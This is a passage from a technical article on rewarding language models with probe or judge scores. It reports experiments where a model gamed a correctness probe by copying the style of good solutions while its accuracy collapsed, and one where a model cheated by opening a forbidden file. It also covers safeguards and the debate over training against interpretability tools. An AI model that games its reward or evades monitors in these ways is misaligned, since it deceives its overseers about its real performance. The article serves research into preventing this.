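and chooses a and b to fit the labels. Here σ is the same squeezing function as in a probe. When only the share of right answers has changed, b stays at 1 and a does all the work. In the gpt-oss example, a is about −1.58, which turns 0.80 into 0.45. The sample has to come from the new questions, and the developer should keep some of it aside to test the result. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one method that was well calibrated on familiar data did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when it moved between sets of mathematics problems.

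Rescaling cannot fix a judge that ranks answers at random. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found AUROCs near 0.5, which is chance level, for a model's confidence on very hard biomedical questions. At best, rescaling those scores would give every answer the same confidence, equal to the average accuracy.

The developer should not use the judge's scores where the judge is untested or has failed. Stacey and colleagues built a gradual version of this rule. Their method measures how far a new hidden state lies from the training data and compares that with the distances of the training examples. It gives the probe and the model's answer probability equal weight for the closest cases, and uses only the answer probability beyond the halfway point of the training distances. On short answers from Llama, the method scored 0.61 under leave-one-out training, better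 than either source alone, and matched the answer probability's 0.57 under the other shifts. It did poorly on long answers because the answer probability was no better than chance, and in that situation the system should give no score.

Measuring a question's distance from the training data won't catch every error. The canal questions might lie well inside the training data and still get inaccurate scores, because the grader made the same mistake there. Of these checks, only testing by topic with independent labels would find such errors.

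When the judge abstains during training, the developer either gets a grader's mark for the answer or leaves the answer out of the training data. Leaving it out keeps an unreliable score from becoming a training target, but the trained model will still state a confidence when a user asks about that topic. The developer therefore needs graded answers on the topics the judge skipped to check whether the model's stated confidence is accurate there.

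## What happens when the model is rewarded for pleasing the judge

A judge can pass every check in the previous section and still fail as a reward, because those checks use answers that were not optimized for the judge's score. Once training rewards high scores, the model gives more of whatever the judge scores highly, including answers that the judge overrates. The problem appears even when a developer simply generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

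### How selection favors the judge's mistakes

Suppose the judge's score for each answer is the answer's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so a developer who keeps the best-scoring of 16 answers gets an average score of 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average the chosen answer is 1.25 units better than the mean and the judge overrates it by 1.25 units.

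The judge in this example has no bias. Its errors average zero across all answers, and only the choice of the highest score makes them positive. The share of the gain that is real is

quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

Halving the standard deviation of the judge's error cuts its variance from 1 to 0.25 and raises the share of the score that reflects real quality from 50% to 80%. Generating more answers doesn't change this share. With the original error, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average score of 4.6 and an average quality of 2.3, so the share is still 50%.

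With errors like these, harder selection always improves quality, though quality rises less than the scores do. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the first scaling study of this effect, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that real reward models behave worse. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to predict its preferences. When they optimized answers for high scores from the small models, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising.

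Independent normal errors can't cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues attributed it mainly to answers unlike those the small models had learned from. For example, if longer answers tend to be better in the training data, a reward model may also give high scores to answers that are far too long. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a law that also accounts for how much preference data was used to train the reward model.

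### Why reinforcement learning selects harder

Choosing among 16 answers leaves the model unchanged, so the developer can only find answers that the model already gives about one time in 16. Reinforcement learning changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, then draws new answers from the changed model. Suppose four rounds of training each raised the average score by 2.5 units without narrowing the spread. The average answer would then score 10, which only about one in a trillion of the original model's answers would reach. A judge trained on a few thousand of the original answers would have had no similar answers to learn from.

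Even a very small group of overrated answers can grow to make up most of a model's answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and one answer in 1,000 is wrong but phrased in a way that makes the judge score it above every right answer. These answers lower the judge's AUROC by at most 0.002, so a developer would hardly notice them in a test. If each training step raised their odds by 10%, they would make up less than 2% of answers after 30 steps and about half after 73.

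The size of the judge's largest errors also matters. In a normal distribution, very large errors are so rare that they hardly affect the average. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare much more slowly. For example, the judge might overrate one answer in 10,000 by 100 units and one in 100 million by 10,000 units. A model could then raise its average score by 5 units by giving answers of the first kind 5% of the time, or of the second kind 0.05% of the time. If these answers are otherwise ordinary, quality would not improve.

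Such a change can be hard to detect. Developers often measure how far training has moved a model with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to each answer. For choosing the best of n answers, it is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

or 1.84 for 16 answers. In the heavy-tailed example, the first change has a KL divergence of only 0.26 and the second 0.005, although each raises the score twice as much as choosing the best of 16.

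Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence and no gain in quality. They also prove, under some further conditions, that if a developer keeps only answers scoring above a cut-off and repeatedly raises the cut-off, the average quality of those answers falls back to where it started. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, optimization keeps improving quality.

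The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails, though they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. A probe whose score lies between 0 and 1 can't give unlimited rewards, which rules out this extreme failure. But training can still push the scores of most of a model's answers close to 1 for the wrong reasons.

### A correctness probe as the reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, tested a very accurate probe as a reward. The model was trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which it must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. For example, given 97, 11 and 46 and a target of 62, one correct answer is 97 − 46 + 11. A program can check every answer, so the probe's mistakes are easy to see.

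They started with a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, that someone had already fine-tuned on Countdown. They trained it for 100 steps of reinforcement learning with the program's marks as the reward. Then they fitted a linear probe to predict, from the model's hidden state at the end of its reasoning, whether its answer would be right. On 406 new puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98.

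The probe worked well as long as it did not affect training. When it picked one of 16 answers to each puzzle, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model answered only the half of the puzzles that the probe scored highest, 98% of its answers were right.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the probe's score the reward and trained for 100 steps. The only other term in the training objective was a small penalty for moving away from a reference model. They ran this training twice, starting once from the model they had fitted the probe to and once from the earlier fine-tuned model. The program kept marking the answers, but its marks no longer affected training.

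| Training step | Model the probe was fitted to: probe's score | Program's score | Earlier model: probe's score | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.863 | 0.190 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.957 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

In the first run, little seemed wrong for about 30 steps. Then the probe's score climbed to 0.99 while the program's score fell from 0.57 to 0.32. This delay would occur if a rare kind of overrated answer spread gradually, as in the calculation above. In the second run, the failure began at once. The probe already overrated the earlier model's answers before training, giving them an average of 0.47 when the program gave 0.30, so ordinary distribution shift may have made the probe easier to exploit.

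The program's scores in the table come from the training log. The paper calls them accuracy, but the program gives 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in a readable format and 0 for anything else. So the averages probably include some partial credit. If every wrong answer earned 0.1, the final scores of 0.321 and 0.166 would mean that 24.6% and 7.3% of answers were right.

A separate test after training supports this reading. The models sometimes wrote several answers in one response, so the test scored only the first. Accuracy fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in the first run and from 29.0% to 7.3% in the second. The paper's summary reports losses of 25 and 22 percentage points, but only the 22 comes from this test. The 25 comes from the training log, and the first run's loss on this test was 31 points.

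### Keeping the style and losing the arithmetic

To see what had changed, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven stylistic features in the reasoning, such as "step by step", "therefore", numbered steps and claims to have verified the result. Responses from the model they had fitted the probe to had two of these features on average, and those with more features were more often right (a correlation of 0.32). The probe could therefore have learned to use style as a sign of correctness.

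After the second run, responses had an average of 4.3 features, and every response had at least three. The correlation with correctness had fallen to 0.03. Judged this time by the last answer in each response, 7.7% of responses were right, compared with 60.7% for the model the probe was fitted to. On the puzzle with 97, 11 and 46, the trained model wrote that it would analyze the problem step by step and began a numbered list. It then answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137 instead of 62.

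This is good evidence that the model kept the style of correct solutions but not the correct arithmetic. It doesn't prove that the style caused the high scores, because the researchers did not add the same phrases to wrong answers and measure the probe's response. Style features also can't be the only way to get a high score, since the model from the first run wrote many answers in each response and the model from the second wrote just one, yet both reached a probe score of 0.99.

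Yeung and Ramaswamy also argue, on weak evidence, that training caused the probe's direction to control the model's answers. Before training, adding the direction to the model's hidden states affected accuracy no more than adding a random direction. After the first run, adding it at one strength gave 25.3% accuracy, against 17.0% for a random direction. But with about 100 puzzles, that difference has a standard error of about six points, and at twice the strength the random direction gave higher accuracy.

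The collapse in accuracy is much too large to be noise, but the study included only one run from each starting point, with one small model, one task and one training algorithm. The collapse shows that a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 on a model's ordinary answers can still be unsafe to use as a reward.

### Rewards for retracting and correcting claims

A larger experiment by researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, had the opposite result. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, to retract or correct its false claims. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR).

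The model first writes a long factual answer. One probe finds the checkable claims, and a second estimates how likely each one is to be false. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the model gets a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct the claim. For example, if the model wrote that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, it could retract the date by writing that it doesn't know the year, or correct it to 1869. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and their scores are the main part of the reward.

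Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model that could search the web to check facts, provided the labels for all four probes. It labelled about five million claims and found 23% of them false. It also graded Gemma's attempts to retract or correct the false ones. Before training, 69% of the retractions succeeded but only 15% of the corrections. The team estimated that using Gemini to score the first 300 steps of training would have cost at least $344,000. The probes cost about $3,800.

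The reward had several parts besides the probe's score. A response got −0.2 if it was unreadable or too long, and 0 if it was vague or did something other than what it claimed to do. Copies of the original Gemma made these checks. Retractions are easier than corrections, so the team capped the reward at 0.65 for retractions and 0.95 for corrections. They adjusted the retraction reward during training to aim for three corrections to every two retractions.

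Limiting the easier reward, the one for retractions, was probably important, because the model might otherwise never have learned to make corrections. After 60 steps, it successfully retracted about half of the false claims that the monitor caught, up from 13%, but the share it corrected had fallen from 4% to 3%. By step 360, it corrected 17% and retracted 36%.

### What the 58% reduction includes

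Prasad and colleagues report a 58% fall in hallucinations (false claims). This figure is for the complete system, in which the probes monitor the model as it writes. Whenever they flag a claim, the model generates 32 possible responses, the reward probes help choose one, and the system inserts it into the text before the model continues. The team's published counts, averaged over three runs, show where the reduction comes from.

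| | False claims per answer | Fall from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with retractions and corrections inserted | 9.6 | 45% |
| After counting which retractions and corrections succeeded | 7.4 | 58% |

The trained model alone accounts for only 10 percentage points. Another 35 points come from inserting retractions and corrections into the text, which makes the model produce fewer false claims later in the same answer. The last 13 points come from false claims that the model successfully retracted or corrected, minus a penalty for true claims that it wrongly changed.

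Much of this benefit does not require training. Monitoring the original model and inserting its own retractions and corrections reduced false claims by 31%. By the same counts, the trained model with only one response per flagged claim reduced them by about 57%, so choosing among 32 responses adds little. Training therefore contributed an estimated 25 percentage points or so to the monitored system's reduction.

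The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on the data used to train the reward probes. In the monitored system, the fine-tuned model reduced false claims by 39%, but without monitoring it made about as many false claims as the original model. This comparison uses only one run, but it suggests that reinforcement learning found better responses than those in the labelled data.

An earlier version of the project used a weaker judge. The team rewarded the model using Gemma's own written ratings of its responses, and the model produced more false claims. The team thought this happened because the ratings did a poor job of separating good responses from bad ones. They never repeated this run with the final method, so the comparison isn't exact, but success clearly depended on the judge's quality.

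### Did the probes still work after training?

During training, the probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text from the model being trained. The team later tested whether the reward probes also worked on the trained model's own hidden states. With 32 responses to choose from, the trained model retracted or corrected about 55% of the false claims that the monitor caught, whichever model supplied the hidden states.

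This means a developer can run the probes without keeping the original model. The result is weaker evidence that the reward probes could still tell good responses from bad ones, because they would also pass this test if they had become equally poor on both sets of hidden states. A better guide is how much choosing responses by score improves the success rate. Choosing among 32 responses raised it from 17% to 31% on the original model, but only from 52% to 55% on the trained model. The probes may have become less accurate on the new responses, or the 32 responses may have become more alike.

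The monitoring probes worked almost as well after training as before, catching 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's. Of the claims they flagged in the trained model's text, 88% were false. Training did not reward high or low scores from these probes, so it did not directly push the model to evade them.

The team also checked whether the model had reduced its errors in undesirable ways. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it had not simply said less. In blind comparisons, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard tests were mostly unchanged. The largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2, on a test of general knowledge.

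After training, the model almost never defended a true claim that the monitor had wrongly flagged. The original model had done so in 29 to 44% of cases, depending on the run. Training gave no reward for maintaining a claim, so the model learned to retract or correct whatever the monitor flagged. The monitor raised only about one false alarm per answer, but users could no longer treat a retraction as a second opinion on whether the claim was false.

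These retractions can also spoil the rest of an answer. In about 3% of answers, an early mistake led the model to keep contradicting itself. When a user asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model at one point wrote that it knew of no such case, then kept discussing the case and retracting its statements.

All these success rates depend on Gemini, which supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools. This setup can catch responses that score well with the probe but not with Gemini, but not responses that exploit Gemini's mistakes. The team checked more than 500 labels by hand with independent web searches, which makes widespread errors less likely. A held-out judge with different weaknesses would have been a stronger test.

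### Why the two experiments might differ

The experiments have so many differences that the contrast between their results has several possible explanations.

| | Countdown | Feature rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.5 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
| Rewarded behavior | Solving a puzzle | Retracting or correcting a flagged claim |
| Hidden states the probe reads | From a copy reloaded from the latest model each round | From a frozen copy of the original model |
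| Other parts of the reward | A small penalty for moving away from a reference model | Checks on readability, detail and type of response, limits on the reward, and a penalty for moving away from a reference model |
| Length of training | 100 steps | 360 steps |
| Final grader | An exact program | The model that labelled the training data |

*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of its own work, emphasizes that the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained can raise its score only by writing different text. In Countdown, the researchers updated the copy during training, so changes in the model's hidden states could also raise the score of the same text. Goodfire argues that its model's behavior was easier to change than its representations, but calls the result only a first data point.

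A frozen copy might not have prevented the problem with the Countdown model, though. The model's text changed in obvious ways, and a probe reading the original model's hidden states might have given the same high scores to confident, well-organized wrong answers. The researchers could check this by running the final responses through the original model and applying the probe.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on this point in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. In one experiment, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a version of Countdown in which it could cheat by opening a forbidden file. They rewarded the model for solutions and subtracted a probe-based cheating score from the reward. The model stopped cheating and solved 96 to 98% of puzzles honestly, whether the score came from a frozen model or the model in training.

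In another experiment, the score was the main training signal, with only a penalty to keep the model close to a teacher. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to avoid harmful answers and again found little difference between the two sources of hidden states. The model's harmfulness score fell from 0.70 to 0.01 with either source, and the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. But the model also answered fewer harmless questions, 80% instead of 98%, whether or not the hidden states were frozen.

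It is more dangerous to let training adjust the hidden states directly to improve the probe's score. In the experiment with the forbidden file, this reduced the original probe's accuracy from 98% to 57%, where 50% is chance. The other methods left it at 87 to 90%. The two main experiments used the score only to make some responses more likely than others, so direct adjustment of the hidden states can't explain why their results differ.

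The extra parts of the reward are a more likely explanation. A vague retraction might score well with a probe, but it received no reward in the Goodfire experiment. The Countdown model's arithmetic went unchecked. Yeung and Ramaswamy found that multiplying the probe's score by the program's score, which caps the reward for wrong answers, avoided the collapse. Developers can also use a probe only to filter out responses, as *Drop the Act* (2026) does alongside a reward for correct answers.

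The tasks may matter just as much. A very small model found it hard to solve the puzzles but easy to copy the style of a good solution, so the easiest way to get a high score from the probe was to copy the style without solving the puzzle. In the Goodfire experiment, the easiest behavior was to retract or correct every flagged claim, which was usually right because nearly nine in ten of those claims were false. The trained model stopped maintaining claims, which suggests that it learned this shortcut.

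Model size could also contribute, since a larger model is better able to learn the intended behavior. Longer training can't explain Goodfire's success by itself, because more steps normally give a model more opportunity to exploit its judge. But Goodfire's learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, was ten times smaller than the Countdown study's, so the number of steps is a poor measure of how much training changed each model.

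A third experiment shows that a probe can supply most of a useful reward without reading the model being trained. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put probes on separate frozen models and used them to reward a 4-billion-parameter model for meeting written criteria in its answers to science questions. With a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the trained model's average score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded these answers and had also labelled the probe's training data. On a separate set of difficult science questions with an answer key, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, so at least part of the improvement did not depend on GPT-4o's grading.

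A probe on an 8-billion-parameter model agreed with GPT-4o more often when tested beforehand but worked worse as a reward, with a final score of only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that it gave too many answers nearly the same high score, which left the model being trained with little to learn from. As in Countdown, the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers did not predict how well it worked as a reward.

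No experiment has yet separated these explanations. Countdown would be a good place to start, because the program can detect any failure. Researchers could repeat the original run with a frozen copy, then with extra checks on the response, and then with a larger model, changing one thing at a time. They could also run the reverse test by removing the extra checks from the Goodfire reward and having a different grader assess the results.

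## Limiting the damage during training

Rewarding a model with a probe's scores ruined the Countdown model and improved Goodfire's, and nobody yet knows exactly why. A developer who trains on a judge's scores therefore has to plan for either result. Several safeguards reduce the risk, each by blocking a different way for the model to get a high score it doesn't deserve.

### Reading the probe on a frozen copy

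If a probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, the same text always gets the same score, no matter how training changes the model's own hidden states. The response with the wrong Suez date would still score 0.4 at the end of training unless the model worded it differently.

Freezing matters most when training works directly on the hidden states. Some methods add the probe's output to the loss, so each update calculates how the hidden state should change to move the score, as in the experiment that left Fel and colleagues' probe barely better than chance. Ordinary reinforcement learning is less direct. Its update is the average, over the model's responses, of

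R × ∇ log π(response)

Here π(response) is the probability the model gives to a response, ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability, and R is the reward. The probe's score enters only through R, a single number that makes the whole response more or less likely. The update therefore has no term for raising the score by changing the hidden states while the words stay the same. Those states can still drift as a side effect of training, but the drift doesn't affect the reward if the probe reads a frozen copy of the model.

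A frozen copy does not stop the model from finding wording that the probe overrates, so Prasad and colleagues combined theirs with checks on the text. They conclude that learning the intended behavior was easier for their model than evading the probe, but that further optimization might change this. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest improving the probe by training it on right and wrong solutions rewritten in the same neutral prose, so that style no longer predicts correctness. They did not test whether such a probe would still be accurate.

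### Capping the reward for wrong answers

If a program or a person can check the answers, the developer can use the check to limit how much reward the model gets from the judge's mistakes. In another Countdown run, Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the program's score, which is at most 0.1 for a wrong answer. A wrong answer with a probe score of 0.99 then received a reward of at most 0.099 instead of 0.99.

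They also tried using the probe only to select responses. The model wrote eight responses to each puzzle, and only the four with the highest probe scores could affect the update. The reward for those four was the program's score alone. The table compares both versions with ordinary training on the program's score. All three runs started from the earlier fine-tuned model and lasted 100 steps.

| Training method | First answer right | Answers per response |
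|---|---|---|
| Program's score alone | 58.3% | 1.83 |
| Program's score × probe's score | 61.1% | 2.32 |
| Program's score, with the probe selecting responses | 59.8% | 0.91 |

The important result is that accuracy did not collapse. The gains of 2.8 and 1.5 percentage points are not statistically significant. The test used 16 responses to each of 500 puzzles, and responses to the same puzzle tend to succeed or fail together, so treating all 8,000 as independent overstates the evidence. Doing so gives p < 0.001 for the larger gain, compared with about 0.18 when using one response per puzzle.

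Even with the cap, two right answers can earn different rewards, so training still favors whatever style the probe scores highly. A right answer with a probe score of 0.05 also earns less than a wrong one with a score of 0.99. Giving wrong answers no credit would prevent that reversal.

The cap also requires a check on every answer, and a developer who has such a check could train on it directly. Capping is more useful when the check covers only part of what matters. For example, Goodfire's checks for readability and relevance could not catch a false correction that was clear and relevant.

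### Letting the judge choose the examples

When the judge only selects examples, a high score can get a wrong answer into the training data but can't raise that answer's reward. Selection still changed the Countdown model's behavior. The average number of answers per response fell by half, to 0.91, which Yeung and Ramaswamy describe as learning to commit early to one answer. At that average, at least 9% of responses contained no answer.

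Selection can also discard good examples. If the probe gives low scores to an unusual but correct method, the model rarely gets to learn from it. Without a grader's marks, selecting by the judge's score over many rounds becomes another way of optimizing for that score.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also describe a design that they have not yet tested, in which the probe only reduces noise. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline from each reward, so that the update depends on whether a response did better than expected. They propose using the probe's average score on the other responses to the same puzzle:

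advantage of response i = program's score for i − average probe score of the others

The baseline doesn't depend on response i, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for writing responses that the probe overrates. By the same reasoning, this design shouldn't make the final model more accurate, though it might make training steadier.

They conclude that the less the probe influences the update, the better the result. Their experiments also fit a simpler explanation, that an exact check in the reward prevents the collapse. Both versions that avoided the collapse kept such a check, and both runs that collapsed had none. Selecting responses with the probe and rewarding them without the program's marks would help separate the two explanations.

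### Training the report but not the answer

If training changes only the stated confidence, the judge's score for each answer is fixed, so the model can't gain by giving a nonsense answer such as "banana" or by imitating the style of a good solution. Earlier tests of the judge also remain relevant, because the model keeps producing the same kinds of answers.

Applying the reward only to the words of the report gives most of this protection, although the answers can still change because they come from the same weights. A developer could prevent this by training a separate set of LoRA weights and switching them on only after the model has finished its answer. The original model would then write every answer as before, but the software would have to switch weights partway through each response.

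This safeguard doesn't correct the judge's own errors, such as its inflated scores for canal answers. It also doesn't protect the training of retractions and corrections, because the judge scores the report itself in that training, and the model can learn to word the report to get a high score.

### Stopping early

Stopping training early can preserve a good model by giving it less time to find the judge's mistakes, but it can't make a bad reward useful. In the first Countdown run, stopping at step 20 would have avoided the collapse, but the program's score was then only 0.01 higher than at the start. In the second run, the program's score was no higher at any reported step than before training.

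The model's KL divergence from its starting point is a poor guide to when to stop training. In the first run, it was 0.10 at step 30 and 0.23 at step 40, so a limit of 0.2 would have ended training before most of the damage. The same limit would have stopped the second run at step 30, when the program's score had already fallen from 0.298 to 0.207.

### Grading new answers during training

A developer can detect overrated answers by having the grader score a sample of new answers throughout training. This can be affordable even when grading everything is not. If Gemini had graded a random 2% of responses in the first 300 steps of Goodfire's training, grading would have cost about $6,900, compared with $344,000 for all of them.

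Prasad and colleagues propose using a more expensive grader when the probe is unsure. This would improve the labels for difficult cases, but it would have missed the Countdown failure, in which the probe gave wrong answers scores near 0.99. The answers sent to the grader should therefore be chosen at random, perhaps with some extra ones from the highest scores.

The developer can use the new labels to refit the judge, as Xu and colleagues do between rounds, or to correct the reward directly. Suppose the grader marks a random share r of the answers. Let J be the judge's score and y the grader's mark. An ungraded answer earns J, and a graded one earns

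J + (y − J)/r

On average, each answer then earns exactly y. For example, if r is 0.1, a wrong answer with a score of 0.99 earns 0.99 nine times in ten and −8.91 one time in ten. These average to 0, so the judge's mistake adds no reward on average, but the occasional large penalties make training noisy. If the grader marked only 2% of answers, the same answer would earn about −48.5 when marked.

Fresh labels can't reveal the grader's own mistakes, and a small sample can miss a rare problem. If one answer in 1,000 exploits the judge, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none.

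### Do held-out judges keep working?

A held-out judge can score every answer with little compute, so it can fill the gaps between graded samples. It is useful only if it stays accurate as the model changes. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested this on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model that had not yet had safety training. They trained it to respond less toxically to toxic comments from the internet.

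The researchers trained each probe on 500 of the model's responses, labeled by a text classifier that detects toxicity. The probe's input was the hidden state at layer 20, averaged over the whole response. For each of 10,000 comments, the original model wrote five responses. The researchers took the responses with the lowest and highest probe scores and trained the model to prefer the lower-scoring one, using direct preference optimization (DPO). They ran this once with a single probe and once with the average of ten. In a third run, they used the text classifier instead of a probe to choose the pairs.

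After training, the researchers tested two held-out probes that had been trained on separate data and had not been used to choose the pairs. They also trained two new probes on the changed model. The original model gave toxic responses 23% of the time.

| What chose the preferred responses | Toxic responses | AUROC of training probes | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
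| Text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The held-out probes stayed accurate when other probes had chosen the training pairs. They were least accurate when the text classifier had chosen the pairs, although that training run used no probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preferences based on probe scores encourage the model to keep the features that probes rely on.

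Chance is another possible explanation. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers describe their measurements as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 responses, of which only 11 to 15 were toxic after training. If the AUROCs come from the same responses, a value of 0.866 has a standard error of about 0.07, as large as the difference between the first two rows.

DPO also optimized against the probes less strongly than reinforcement learning would have. All the pairs came from the original model, so training never rewarded the model for generating new responses that the probes misjudged.

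Wehner and Fritz also tried a more direct method, fine-tuning the model on toxic comments with the probe's output added to the loss as a penalty. The model gave toxic responses 35% of the time, compared with 38% without the penalty. Held-out probes again lost little. Their AUROC was 0.957 without the penalty, 0.947 with one training probe and 0.943 with ten. They think that training lowered the probes' scores but left the responses in much the same order. Such a change would spoil the calibration of a judge of correctness.

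The held-out probes differed from the training probes only in their data. Both sets read the same layer and were trained on the same classifier's labels, so both would reproduce any mistakes in those labels. A better held-out judge would also use a different grader and a different source of information, such as the text instead of the hidden states.

Even holding out a judge does not guarantee its independence. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026) reports that, in experiments with one model in one coding environment, training on one kind of judge sometimes made another kind less accurate. The samples were small, but the result is a good reason to use new labels to check that the held-out judge is still accurate.

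### A stopping rule

The developer can combine the held-out judge and the graded sample in one rule. At regular checkpoints, the model answers a fixed set of questions that it does not train on. The developer records the average scores from the training judge and the held-out judge, and the accuracy of a graded sample. If the training judge's score has risen since the start and either of the other two figures has not, the developer stops training and goes back to the last checkpoint at which all three had improved, or to the original model if there is none.

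The rule would have halted the first Countdown run by step 40 and the second by step 20 if it had used the program's score as the graded measure. At both points, the probe's score was higher than at the start and the program's score was lower.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. With 400 graded answers, accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a real gain of one point could easily look like a loss. Comparing each checkpoint with the start of training, instead of the previous checkpoint, lets small gains add up until they are large enough to detect.

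When training changes only the stated confidence, the judge's scores for the answers stay the same, so the rule needs different measures. The developer can compute one Brier score against the judge's scores and another against the grader's marks, and should stop training if the first improves and the second does not. For example, if the model originally stated 30% for the canal answers, training would move it towards the judge's 67% and away from the true 20%. The developer should compute both scores by topic as well as overall.

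After halting a run that fails a held-out judge, the developer can keep the judge's verdict informative by discarding the run. If they adjust the run until it passes, the verdict may no longer be informative. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) gives an example that supports this, using a test of whether AI systems have the goals their developers intended. Suppose 10 of 100 training methods produce a good model, and the test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. Nine good models and nine bad ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good. If the developer instead trains every model to pass, all 100 may pass, and a passing model then has only a 10% chance of being good.

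Discarding a run and trying another method won't help if all the methods share a flaw. A developer who chooses each new method by looking at earlier held-out scores is also gradually optimizing for those scores. Checking the held-out judge more often catches problems sooner but makes this optimization more likely. Developers should therefore keep one graded set aside until they have made all their decisions.

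### Why agreement stops being evidence

Training also makes agreement between the model and the judge weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose the model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the judge gives a high score to 80 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Before training, the model's self-reports are equally accurate, and their mistakes are independent of the judge's. On average, both rate 68 answers highly, and 64 of those (94%) are right. After training, the self-reports copy the judge's scores, so both rate the same 100 answers highly, and 80% of those are right.

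| Judge's score | Model's confidence | Before training: right | Before training: wrong | After training: right | After training: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 64 | 4 | 80 | 20 |
| High | Low | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | High | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | Low | 4 | 64 | 20 | 80 |

Before training, an answer that both the model and the judge rate highly is right 64 times out of 68, or 94% of the time. After training, it is right 80 times out of 100, the same rate the judge's score alone would indicate. The two now agree on all 200 answers, up from 136, so someone who took agreement as a sign of reliability would trust the system more, even though the model's confidence no longer adds any information to the judge's score.

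Testing the report alone would not reveal this loss, because it judges 80% of the answers correctly both before and after. The loss can also be partial. If the report copied the judge on a random half of the answers and kept its original verdict on the rest, both would rate the same 72 right answers and 12 wrong ones highly, so 86% of those answers would be right.

Real models usually start with worse reports than this, so training on the judge may still be worthwhile. But a developer who wants an independent check afterwards needs a source that was not used in training.

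### The dispute over training on a model's internals

Some AI safety writers think developers should not train on a model's internals at all. Zvi Mowshowitz calls doing so "the most forbidden technique". In a 2025 passage quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026), he argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model reached it or on the tools they use to analyze the model. Developers use those tools to detect misbehavior, and training on the results teaches the model to defeat them.

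Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same objection in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay on why he expects advanced AI to be catastrophic. He argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The argument is strongest when the detector is the only evidence available, because its readings would improve whether training had succeeded or failed.

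Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, agrees with both of them about the straightforward training of language models, but he defends a narrower possibility based on his view of the human brain. A person's belief that a distant friend is suffering can trigger an unpleasant feeling, so the brain's reward system responds to something inside the brain. He thinks the reward changes what the person wants without directly changing what they believe, so the system that reads beliefs doesn't create direct pressure to distort them.

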